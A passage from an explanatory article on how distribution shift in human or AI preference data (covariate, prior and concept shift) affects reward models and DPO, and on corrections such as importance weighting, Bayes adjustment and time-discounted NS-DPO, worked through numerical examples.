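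Chen and colleagues give a formula for how reweighting affects precision. If the ratios at each step are independent and follow the same distribution, the average squared weight equals the average squared ratio for one step, raised to the power of the number of steps. Dividing the number of comparisons by the average squared weight gives roughly the effective sample size. For example, if each token's ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, the average squared ratio is 1.01. For a pair with 600 tokens, the average squared weight is then about 390, so 10,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 26.

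This explains why Ackermann and colleagues flattened their weights so heavily. In the example with how-to and factual prompts, taking the square root of each weight raises the effective sample size from about 5,700 to 8,400, but the weighted win rate of the detailed response only falls to 55%, halfway between January's figure and July's. An exponent of zero makes all weights equal and removes the correction.

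Another option is to cap the weights. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) does this for DPO and related methods, where the weights apply directly to the policy's loss. Capping also introduces bias, because it limits the influence of the comparisons that the new policy makes much more likely.

### Models that gain little from weighting

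Weighting helps when a model can't avoid errors, because the weights affect which inputs it gets wrong. A model that can represent every preference probability has no such trade-off. Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who introduced importance weighting for covariate shift in 2000, recognised this, as Tian (2024) explains in the course slides *Lecture 3*. The true preference probability gives the lowest expected loss for each input, so it also gives the lowest total loss however the inputs are weighted.

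Weighting can even harm such a model if the same parameters serve many kinds of input, because it reduces the influence of comparisons that still carry information. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that for a large class of problems with a correct model, no method beats unweighted training by more than a constant factor. The same paper finds weighting optimal in certain worst cases where the model is wrong, and *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that models are often wrong in practice.

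Large neural networks complicate reweighting because they can fit every training example without being right about new ones. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image classifier to tell cats from dogs and weighted the two classes by ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data, the differently weighted networks classified about the same share of test images as dogs. They saw a similar pattern in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect, but the size of the effect then depended on both the weights and the strength of the penalty.

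Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theory for these results in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traced the problem to the loss function. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower its loss further by widening the margin m, the gap between its score for the right answer and its score for the wrong one. The standard loss shrinks roughly like e⁻ᵐ, so multiplying it by 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5 points, which hardly matters once margins are in the hundreds. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, as a power of m, the same weight changes the margin by a fixed proportion, and its effect persists. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) describes methods that re-estimate the weights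 throughout training and perform well with deep networks on large datasets, though they require substantial computation.

Reward models can have the same problem. The Bradley–Terry loss also shrinks like e⁻ᵐ, where m is the score gap between winner and loser, and a large model can fit every verdict when each pair has only one. Stopping after one or two passes over the data probably preserves more of the weights' effect, since Byrd and Lipton found it strongest early in training.

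### When the raters' judgments have changed

All these difficulties arise even if the preference probability is unchanged. If it has changed, the weights don't correct for the change, because they depend only on the distribution of inputs. Suppose July's prompts and responses have the same distribution as January's, but raters have come to prefer shorter answers, and the more detailed response now wins 45% of the time. Every weight is 1, because P_July(input) equals P_January(input) for every input. The weighted reward model is therefore identical to the unweighted one and still predicts that the more detailed response will win 65% of the time.

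The developer would see no warning in the weights. They depend only on the inputs, which haven't changed, so the effective sample size is the full 10,000, the best possible value.

If the inputs and the preferences both change, weighting can make the error larger. Suppose the mix of prompts shifts as before, but raters also come to like detail more, choosing the detailed response 90% of the time on how-to prompts and 60% on factual ones. The detailed response then wins 69% of July's comparisons. January's unweighted figure of 65% is 4 points too low, and weighting reduces it to 45%, which is 24 points too low.

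Weights can reflect a change in preferences only if the developer has some new verdicts. Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift*, estimate the ratio for whole comparisons, including the verdict, from a small set of labelled comparisons that match the intended use. Their version of DPO therefore doesn't assume which part of the distribution has changed, but the old data must contain comparisons that agree with the new preferences. In one experiment, the training data mixed verdicts that reflected American culture with verdicts that reflected Indian culture, and the weights were meant to favour the Indian ones. Across all their experiments, they report a win rate about 4% better than standard DPO's, but the improvement was smaller in this experiment than in those where the prompts or responses had shifted.

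## Changes in how often each verdict is given

In prior shift, the verdict shares change but the distribution of inputs within each verdict stays the same. In pairwise data, a fall in the detailed response's share of wins from 65% to 45% usually isn't prior shift, partly because of how datasets code the verdict and partly because few real events change the verdict shares without also changing those distributions.

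### Why "the first response wins" stays at one half

A collection form has to show one response first, on the left or at the top. Suppose the software picks the order at random and raters ignore it. If raters prefer A to B with probability p, then

P(first response wins) = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

The p cancels, so the result is the same for every pair and every mix of pairs. Even if raters reversed all their preferences between January and July, the first response would win half the comparisons in both months. This label therefore can't undergo prior shift, and a correction based on how often each verdict is given would give every comparison a weight of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

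If the order is random and the first response's share of verdicts differs from one half by more than chance, position is affecting the raters. If a fraction b of verdicts go to the first response whatever it contains, the first response wins ½ + b/2 of the time. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, favoured the first response 60% of the time, which would correspond to b = 20%. With random order, those verdicts split evenly between A and B on average, so a true preference of 80% appears as 74%. A bias of the same strength on every input can only pull shares towards 50%, so it could not by itself move the detailed response's share from 65% to 45%.

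A share of exactly 50% doesn't prove that there is no bias, because some raters may favour the first position and others the second. Showing each pair in both orders is a better test. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) did this with three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model. The largest chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In those cases, the largest nearly always chose the response shown first, while the other two nearly always chose the second. Over both orders, the response shown first won about 58% of the time with the largest model, 41% with the middle one and 23% with the smallest. If a developer replaced the largest model with the middle one between rounds, this share would drop by about 17 points on identical inputs, which would be concept shift because the labeller changed.

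Newer AI labellers also differ in which position they favour. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI annotator agreed with human verdicts 63.0% of the time when the response people had chosen came first, and 69.3% when it came second.

The calculation depends on the two responses being shown in random order, which real datasets don't always guarantee. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report that human annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, a gap too large to be chance over roughly 9,100 tasks. They suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response annotators read last may have made a stronger impression. Helpfulness ratings of the individual responses show a similar gap, but they don't reveal which explanation is right, because annotators gave them while looking at both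 responses. Randomising the order, or recording which model wrote which response, would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Labels that can change

In datasets that store only a chosen and a rejected response, every record has the same label, so there is no label mix to estimate or correct. Wang and colleagues trained some models on data containing every pair in both orders, with the verdict adjusted to match. This reduces position bias in the model, but it fixes the first response's share of wins at exactly 50%, so the augmented data no longer shows the annotators' position bias.

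The share of labels is informative only for verdicts that mean the same thing when the two responses are swapped, or for classes that the developer defines by some property of the responses.

| How the dataset codes the verdict | Can its share change between rounds? |
|---|---|
| The first response wins | Only through position bias, if the order is random |
| The chosen response wins | No, it is always 100% |
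| Tie, or both are bad | Yes |
| Strength of preference, ignoring direction | Yes |
| The more detailed response wins | Yes |

Collection forms differ in which verdicts they offer. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, can say that both responses are bad. The form in HelpSteer2-Preference offers six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", plus "Neither response is valid". It has no option for a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. If a developer removed the tie option between January and July, the share of ties would fall to zero even if raters' opinions of the responses stayed the same.

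### A changed share is not necessarily prior shift

Covariate shift and concept shift also change verdict shares. In the example with how-to and factual prompts, the detailed response's share of wins fell although the raters' preferences stayed the same. To check whether this is also prior shift, one can compare the inputs within a verdict across the two months. How-to prompts made up 86% of the comparisons that the detailed response won in January and 53% in July. Under prior shift, that figure would have stayed at 86%.

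Moreno-Torres and colleagues give two incompatible conditions for prior shift. Their formal definition requires P(x | y) to stay the same while P(y) changes, but their closing summary requires P(y | x) to stay the same. If P(y | x) is fixed, P(y) can change only because P(x) has changed, which is covariate shift. The summary is probably a mistake, since the paper's worked example follows the formal definition. Tasche (2022) also follows the formal definition when citing the paper in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*.

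The slip matters for preference data because the two conditions call for different corrections. Under the formal definition, the preference probability changes for nearly every input, so even a perfect model of January's data needs adjusting, whereas under the condition in the summary it does not. A developer who relied on the summary and mistook the how-to and factual example for prior shift would adjust predictions that were already right.

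### Selecting comparisons by their verdicts

Genuine prior shift in preference data usually occurs because a person or program uses the verdicts to decide which comparisons to keep. Selection is also a common cause in other fields. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes prior shift as arising more often from deliberately over-representing a rare class in the training data than from a change in how common a disease is.

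Moreno-Torres and colleagues define the relevant kind of selection as one in which the chance of keeping an example depends only on its label. All inputs with the same verdict are then equally likely to be kept, so the distribution of inputs within each verdict does not change.

Suppose July's prompts, responses and raters are all like January's, and the detailed response again wins 65% of the comparisons. Someone on the team worries that the policy is becoming too wordy, so the data pipeline keeps only a random 44% of the comparisons that the detailed response won, and all of those it lost. Out of every 100 comparisons, 28.6 wins and 35 losses remain, so the detailed response wins 28.6 / 63.6 = 45% of the stored comparisons.

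| | All comparisons | Stored comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed response wins, overall | 65% | 45% |
| Detailed response wins, how-to prompts | 80% | 64% |
| Detailed response wins, factual prompts | 30% | 16% |
| How-to prompts among all comparisons | 70% | 61% |
| How-to prompts among the detailed response's wins | 86% | 86% |
| How-to prompts among its losses | 40% | 40% |

The last two rows show that this is prior shift. It is easy to mistake for concept shift because, in the second and third rows, raters appear to have turned against detail on both types of prompt.

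Discarding 56% of the detailed response's wins multiplies its odds of winning by 0.44 for every input. The Bradley–Terry score gap is the logarithm of those odds, so every gap shifts by 0.82 points against the detailed response. A flexible reward model trained on the stored data would put the detailed response 0.57 points ahead on how-to prompts, instead of 1.39, and 1.67 points behind on factual prompts, instead of 0.85. The pipeline in effect penalizes detail, even on the how-to prompts where raters want it.

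The developer might want such a penalty, but should then choose its size deliberately. Storkey makes a similar point about balanced classes in his chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. Anyone who balances the training data and doesn't correct for it afterwards is in effect assuming that the resulting bias matches how much worse one kind of error is than another.

Dropping ties is fairly harmless to a model of winners and losers. Suppose 10% of how-to comparisons and 50% of factual ones end in ties. Dropping them turns an equal mix of prompts into one that is 64% how-to. Among comparisons with a winner, however, each input keeps its preference probability, so a developer who looks only at those comparisons sees a covariate shift.

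Dropping pairs on which raters disagree has a larger effect. Wang and colleagues sent each task to three to five annotators and kept the three most similar ratings. They removed 10% of tasks because these ratings were more than two points apart, then removed the 22% of remaining tasks whose average rating rounded to zero. For example, ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, so the task is dropped even though two of the three annotators preferred Response 1. The two rules leave only tasks on which the three closest ratings favour the same response.

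They did this to remove noisy labels, and agreement between annotators did improve. But the filter also makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose three raters judge each pair independently, and each has a 70% chance of preferring A. All three choose A 34% of the time and all three choose B 3% of the time, so A wins 93% of the unanimous pairs. Keeping only the unanimous pairs triples the score gap, from 0.85 to 2.54 points. If a developer introduces such a filter in July, its raters will seem much more certain than they were in January.

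### Adjusting predictions to new shares

If the change really is prior shift, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. The standard reference, from 2002, is by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Their motivating case is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, although in the clinic most patients are healthy. The formula multiplies the model's old probability for each label by the ratio of the new share to the old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

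new P(verdict | input) = old P(verdict | input) × (new share / old share) ÷ total

where "total" is the sum of these products over all verdicts.

The reward model trained on the stored July comparisons gives the detailed response a 64% chance of winning on how-to prompts. The developer knows that the detailed response's share of wins was 65% before the selection and 45% after it. Multiplying the model's probability for each verdict by that verdict's share before the selection and dividing by its share after gives 0.64 × 0.65 / 0.45 = 0.92 for a win and 0.36 × 0.35 / 0.55 = 0.23 for a loss. Rescaling the two results to sum to 1 makes the probability of a win 80%, which is the raters' true preference probability. On factual prompts, the same calculation corrects 16% to 30%.

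This adjusts a prediction about a pair, but policy training uses scores for single responses, so it is easier to correct the reward model's training by weighting each surviving win for the detailed response by 1 / 0.44 = 2.27. Unlike weights that depend only on the input, these change the best-fitting preference probability for each input, so they affect even a model flexible enough to represent every preference. Long training can still erase their effect, as it did with Byrd and Lipton's label weights.

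The formula makes predictions worse when it is applied to the wrong kind of shift. In the example where only the mix of prompts changed, January's model is still correct in July. Adjusting it for the fall in the detailed response's overall win rate from 65% to 45% lowers its prediction from 80% to 64% on how-to prompts and from 30% to 16% on factual ones. Its average prediction over July's prompts is then 30% instead of the correct 45%, because the adjustment counts the effect of the new mix twice.

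Saerens and colleagues also give a procedure for when the new shares are unknown. It is an instance of the EM algorithm, a general method for estimating quantities when part of the data is missing. The procedure starts with the old shares and the model's predictions on the new, unlabelled inputs. It averages the predictions to get a new estimate of the shares, uses the formula to adjust the predictions to that estimate, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

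In tests on three medical datasets, they trained neural networks on equal numbers of both classes and applied them to data where one class made up 20%. The adjustment raised accuracy from 67% to 76% for diabetes and from 68% to 76% for liver disorders, but only from 91% to 92% for breast cancer. In a separate test on artificial data whose class shares had not changed, it lowered accuracy very slightly, so they recommend testing for a change before adjusting. They built all these test sets by selecting cases according to class, which made the prior-shift assumption true by design.

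### Estimating the new shares from unlabelled inputs

The EM procedure needs reasonably accurate probabilities from the model. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses a method that works even with a biased classifier, as long as its pattern of errors is known. Epidemiologists used the same idea in the 1960s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

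Suppose the developer trains a classifier on January's data to read a prompt and two responses and flag the comparisons that raters would call "both are bad". On held-out January comparisons, it flags 60% of those that raters did call bad and 10% of the rest. In January, raters gave this verdict 17% of the time. The classifier's flag rate was therefore

0.17 × 60% + 0.83 × 10% = 18.5%

In July the developer has new inputs but no verdicts. If the inputs within each verdict are the same as before, the classifier still flags 60% of the bad cases and 10% of the rest. Writing s for the unknown share of "both are bad" verdicts,

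July flag rate = 60% × s + 10% × (1 − s), so s = (July flag rate − 10%) / 50%

A flag rate of 22.5% gives s = 25%. The developer can weight January's "both are bad" comparisons by 0.25 / 0.17 = 1.47 and the rest by 0.75 / 0.83 = 0.90, and retrain.

Selection can produce this case. Suppose raters have always given the verdict 25% of the time, but January's pipeline discarded at random 39% of the comparisons that received it, which lowered its share to 17%. If July's pipeline discards nothing, the share returns to 25%, and the method recovers that figure.

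With more than two verdicts, the same calculation uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label. The matrix must be invertible, so the classifier's answers must be distributed differently for each verdict. Every verdict that occurs in July must also occur in January's data, so the method can't estimate the share of a verdict added to the form after January.

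A weak classifier makes the estimate imprecise. Here the calculation divides by 50%, the difference between the two flag rates, so any error in July's flag rate is doubled in the estimated share. With 1,000 July inputs, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for the flag rate and 2.6 for the estimated share. If the classifier flagged both groups at the same rate, the share could not be estimated from the data.

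Lipton and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They changed the class shares by selecting images by class, which guaranteed, as in the medical tests, that P(x | y) stayed the same. The method estimated the new shares well and improved accuracy. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also attributes the success of several such estimators under prior shift to the unchanged P(x | y).

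### When raters become stricter

Now suppose July's prompts and responses are like January's, but raters have become harder to please and reject both responses 25% of the time instead of 17%. The classifier's only input is the text, which hasn't changed, so its flag rate stays at 18.5%. The formula still gives s = (18.5% − 10%) / 50% = 17%, so the method detects no change.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the label shares are unchanged if and only if the distribution of the classifier's predictions is unchanged. For preference data, a constant flag rate would therefore wrongly suggest that the verdict shares haven't changed. A better classifier or a larger sample of July inputs wouldn't help, and the EM procedure fails in the same way because it also relies on inputs without verdicts.

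Raters could realistically become stricter even when the inputs stay the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that the conditions under which people annotate may systematically alter what they reward, and that shared conditions may push many raters in the same direction at once. Rewritten instructions that ask raters to reject any response with a factual error would also make their judgments stricter.

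The method also gives a wrong estimate under covariate shift. In January, raters gave the verdict "both are bad" to 55% of flagged comparisons and 8% of unflagged ones. Suppose these rates hold in July, but users ask harder questions and the flag rate rises to 22.5%. The true share of "both are bad" verdicts is then 22.5% × 55% + 77.5% × 8%, or about 19%. The method again reports 25%, because the flag rate is the only July data it uses.

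| What changed between January and July | July flag rate | True July share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by verdict (prior shift) | 22.5% | 25% | 25% |
| More flagged inputs, same standards (covariate shift) | 22.5% | 19% | 25% |
| Stricter raters, same inputs (concept shift) | 18.5% | 25% | 17% |

When the EM procedure is applied to the 22.5% flag rate, its first pass averages January's predictions over July's inputs and gives 19%, the correct estimate under covariate shift. Further passes raise the estimate to 25%, which is correct under prior shift. The unlabelled inputs are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to decide when to stop. More generally, Tasche notes that without labels on the new data, one can't know in advance which shift has occurred, although the estimates under the two shifts tend to differ noticeably. He suggests choosing by causal direction,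 as Storkey does. In preference data, that favours covariate shift unless someone has selected the data by verdict.

Lipton and colleagues offer a check on the assumption, which is to reweight January's inputs by the estimated verdict weights and test whether they then resemble July's. This can reveal some covariate shifts, for example if July's flagged prompts concern subjects that were rare among January's bad cases. But if the raters became stricter, every estimated weight is 1 and the inputs match, so the check finds nothing wrong.

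They also recommend the method as one of the first things to try even where the assumption doesn't hold. This is poor advice for preference data, where the assumption usually fails and the method then gives a wrong answer that looks precise, though it may be reasonable for medical images, where a disease produces what the scan shows. If the developer has selected comparisons by verdict, the pipeline's records give the exact proportions it kept, and the correction needs no classifier. Otherwise, it is safer to estimate the new share from a few hundred fresh verdicts on July's inputs. With 500 verdicts, the estimate would have a standard error of about 2 points, and it would be valid whichever kind of shift had occurred.

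## Changes in the probability that raters prefer a given response

Suppose that prompts and responses have the same distribution in July as in January, with 70% how-to and 30% factual prompts, but raters like detail less than they did. The more detailed response now wins 60% of the time on how-to prompts, down from 80%, and 10% of the time on factual prompts, down from 30%.

Its overall share of wins again falls from 65% in January to 45% in July:

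0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

This is concept shift, and a reward model that learned January's preferences perfectly is wrong about every input. On how-to prompts, it scores the detailed response 1.39 points above the other response, but the lead that fits July's verdicts is only 0.41. On factual prompts, it scores the detailed response 0.85 points below the other, when the gap should be 2.20. On both types of prompt, a policy trained with this model would give more detail than July's raters want.

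Accuracy is a poor measure of the damage caused by this shift. The January model correctly predicts 77% of January's comparisons and 69% of July's, but a model retrained on July's verdicts would also reach only 69%, because the response that raters are more likely to prefer hasn't changed for either type of prompt. The retrained model would assign different probabilities, which determine how strongly training pushes the policy towards detail.

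The Bayes' rule adjustment for prior shift would happen to help here, since its predictions of 64% and 16% are fairly close to the true 60% and 10%. It shifts every score gap against the more detailed response, and raters' preferences shifted in that direction for both how-to and factual questions. If raters had instead come to want more detail in how-to answers and far less in factual ones, the adjustment would have made the how-to predictions worse.

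### Three forms of change

Across many pairs, the Bradley–Terry score gaps can change in different ways, and some changes are much easier to correct than others.

Raters' preference between two responses can reverse, usually because they change how much weight they give some feature. It doesn't reverse for either type of prompt in the example, but both gaps move about one point against the detailed response. Suppose that on a third type, the detailed response won 60% of the time in January, a lead of 0.41 points. A one-point move would put it 0.59 points behind, and it would win 36% of the time. Correcting a reversal requires new information about which pairs reversed.

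Alternatively, all gaps can shrink or grow by the same factor without changing the order of the responses. Halving a gap of 1 lowers a preference probability from 73% to 62%. Gaps might shrink if raters worked less carefully or disagreed more with one another. Halving both gaps in the example would give 67% on how-to prompts and 40% on factual ones, or 59% overall. Even shrinking them to zero would lower the overall share only to 50%, so this kind of change cannot by itself explain July's 45%.

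A change of scale still affects the policy, because halving every score gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model. The developer can correct for this by estimating one number, the factor by which the gaps changed. With 500 new verdicts on pairs whose old gap was 1, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.09 if the factor were 0.5.

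Finally, raters can change how good a response must be to be acceptable without changing which of two responses they prefer. A rater calls both responses bad when both scores fall below a threshold. Raising the threshold doesn't change the difference between the scores, so the Bradley–Terry loss on a given comparison stays the same. But raters then give more "both are bad" verdicts, and dropping those comparisons can change the mix of prompts in the rest. If July's raters rejected both responses on half of how-to prompts and on no factual ones, they would prefer the detailed response in 57% of the remaining comparisons, down from 65%.

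Changes in a rater's standards cause more trouble when people rate items one at a time than when they compare them. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) trains control policies on numerical feedback that people give in real time while their standards shift. If a rating is the quality of the behaviour plus an offset for the rater's current standard, subtracting two ratings given close together cancels the offset. The method therefore turns ratings within a short moving window into pairwise preferences, and treats differences below 5% of the feedback range as no preference.

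### Revised instructions

Rating instructions specify which qualities matter most, so revising them can change which response raters prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they revised their instructions during the project as they better understood what they wanted to measure. Their labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

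If a user asks how to pick a lock, and one response explains while another declines, raters would probably prefer the explanation under the first rule but may prefer the refusal under the second. The documented change is between training labels and evaluation labels, so the policy was trained on one standard and evaluated on another. This doesn't show how much preferences changed from one training round to the next.

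A more recent Guardian article, reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a rater on Google's Gemini whose job was to choose which of two responses best followed the guidelines. She said that raters got very little information, or that the guidelines changed too fast to apply consistently. This is one worker's account and includes no figures. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google replied that raters' feedback helps measure how well its systems work but does not directly affect its algorithms or models.

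Android Authority, citing TechCrunch, reports that raters of Gemini's answers used to be told to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, for example in coding or maths, but were later told not to skip prompts that require specialist knowledge. If the new rule were applied to comparisons, specialist prompts that nobody would have rated before could enter the data, which is covariate shift. Non-experts might also be less able to tell which response is better, so preference probabilities on specialist prompts would move towards 50%, which is concept shift.

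### Changed facts and changed tastes

Raters can apply the same standard to the same response and still reach a different verdict because the world has changed. If a country elects a new prime minister, a response that names the old one becomes wrong. A person's judgment of advice can also change after they act on it and see the result. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgments collected during a conversation can mislead when the consequences of a response appear only afterwards.

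Counting the date as part of the input would remove this problem only by definition, because the preference probability for "this prompt in January" never changes. January's data would contain no July inputs, so the support condition for importance weighting would fail everywhere, and the developer would still need to know whether raters' January preferences hold in July.

Changes in preference are harder to establish, because people give different answers to the same question even when their preferences haven't changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. On average, people departed from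 their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair was difficult.

That figure alone is not evidence of drift, because someone with a constant 90% chance of choosing patient A will still choose differently about 10% of the time. Keswani and colleagues found stronger evidence when they fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, whereas constant random error would produce the same disagreement at any interval.

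Some participants seemed to use fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on, while others changed in no clear direction. For both reasons, a developer should be careful about applying these results to preference data. Concept shift concerns the whole rater pool, whose preference probability stays the same if as many people move towards A as towards B.

### A new version of an AI judge

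When an AI model provides the preference labels, replacing it with a newer version can change all of them at once. Researchers can run both versions on the same items, so the evidence of a change is cleaner than it is for human raters.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three changes that closely match the three forms above.

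| Change in the judge | Effect on scores | Example | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | All scores move, the order holds | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6, more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations | Recalibrate |
| Order | Some items change places | Gemma 3 → 4 | Rescore the items or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | Scores bunch together | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2, 93% of scores on one value | Don't use the new judge |

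The examples mix different kinds of change. Qwen's was mostly a change of origin, but the new version also reordered proposals more than a second run of the same version did. The Gemma results also suggest reordering, because Gemma 3's and Gemma 4's rankings agreed less with each other than either version's ranking agreed with its own second run. Gemma 4 was also stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, but this is weaker evidence of reordering because wider gaps between proposals could produce the same pattern without changing their order.

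The new Mistral version gave tied scores to 86% of proposal pairs. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still separated good proposals from flawed ones, so only the final score had stopped being informative. Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before it scores anything that matters.

Newer versions can be stricter or more lenient. Qwen and the new Mistral version both gave higher average scores, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations on the full set of proposals. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that severity changed in all five version updates it tested on essay grading. Agreement scores clearly changed in four of the five, although the researchers had predicted they would stay the same. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6.

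In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), the share of research papers that an AI reviewer would accept fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. No paper moved from reject to accept. A stricter threshold for acceptance would produce this pattern, but accept-or-reject verdicts can't show whether the ranking of the accepted papers also changed.

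All these judges scored items one at a time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) comes closer to preference data by giving different judges the same pairs of responses, including about 2,000 from Chatbot Arena. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax model, and none of the nine tests was statistically significant.

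However, judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. Two judges that each get 70% of pairs right could disagree on as many as 60% of them if they make their mistakes on different pairs. Yang and colleagues used a significance test that compares how many verdicts became right with how many became wrong, so equal numbers of each cancel out.

Their tests of bias are more relevant to the running example. They padded responses with harmless filler and measured how much this swayed each judge. The measure was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax releases. If a developer replaced a judge like the small Qwen3 model with one like the MiniMax releases, longer responses could lose their advantage even though no person's taste had changed.

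A chatbot used as a judge can also change while its name stays the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports 16,500 judgments of single items, collected over 30 days in September and October 2026. Twice a day, five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions by US presidents, from −5 to +5, and 15 hypothetical reforms. For four of the five configurations, scores of presidential actions 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores one day apart. Changing the order of the items from one day to the next had at least as large an effect, 0.08 to 0.20 points.

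Vasilyev also identified three abrupt changes in the services. After Mistral moved the account to a new interface, the average size of its scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for its knowledge cutoff and rated the reforms as less effective. On five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5, Opus 5 scored 8% or 14% of actions as zero, depending on its effort setting, compared with at most 2.5% in the other periods. The interface did not show this last change. Scores that move towards zero suggest smaller gaps between items, but scores given to one policy at a time don't show how the probability of preferring one chatbot response to another would change.

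A change of AI judge is easier to repair than a change in human raters, if the developer notices it. The developer can have the new version judge the old pairs again and discard the old verdicts.

### Why unlabelled inputs cannot reveal the change

In the running example, the developer could collect a million July prompts with their responses and still not know that raters' preferences had changed, because concept shift by definition leaves the distribution of prompts and responses unchanged.

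Let q₁ and q₂ be two possible sets of July preference probabilities, and let P(x) be July's distribution of inputs, the same in both cases. The probability of drawing a particular sample of n unlabelled inputs is

P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ)

The distribution of July's unlabelled inputs is the same whether q₁ or q₂ is true, and so is the distribution of January's data. Any method that uses only January's comparisons and July's unlabelled inputs therefore returns each possible answer with the same probability in both cases.

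Suppose raters prefer the detailed response 80% of the time on one kind of input and 30% on another in January (q₁), and 60% and 10% in July (q₂). The first kind makes up 70% of inputs in both months, so the detailed response's overall win share falls from 65% to 45%. A drift test that uses only the inputs and has a 5% false alarm rate under q₁ also raises an alarm 5% of the time under q₂, so it is no better than chance. Any single estimate of the win share from the inputs alone must be wrong by at least 10 points in one of the two months. More inputs or a larger model cannot improve the test or reduce this minimum error.

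Measures of drift have the same limit, because calculating a change in the relation between inputs and labels requires verdicts from both months. *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, by Webb, Lee and colleagues, measures changes in the inputs, the labels and this relation separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the running example, with inputs sorted by prompt type, the change in inputs is 0 and the change in the relation is 0.20. In the earlier example where only the mix of prompts changed, they are 0.40 and 0. The change in verdict shares is 0.20 in both examples.

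Given the proof, a developer can correct for concept shift only by collecting new verdicts or by assuming something about how preferences change. If the new verdicts cover only part of the inputs, the developer still needs some assumption to infer from them what raters would say about the rest.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) takes the first approach. Its reward model receives a few current comparisons as input and infers the new preferences from them without retraining. Knowing only which response won each comparison may not be enough to determine the scores, so the method can also use how long people took to choose, which indicates how strong a preference is.

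### Non-Stationary DPO

The second way is to assume that recent verdicts are better evidence of current preferences than old ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, build this assumption into DPO and call the result Non-Stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. They start from a Bradley–Terry model in which scores depend on time:

P(A beats B | x, t) = σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t))

The developer wants the scores at the current time, T. NS-DPO doesn't try to reconstruct the scores at every earlier time. It fits one set of scores to all the data but gives less weight to older verdicts:

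loss = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × [−log σ(r(x, winner, T) − r(x, loser, T))]

Here t is the batch in which a verdict was collected, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The newest batch has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. The method then replaces the score with DPO's log-ratio term. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss.

This weight doesn't depend on the input, unlike an importance weight for covariate shift, so a how-to comparison and a factual one from the same batch count equally. Son and colleagues also assume that the distribution of prompts stays fixed over time, so their setting is concept shift in the strict sense.

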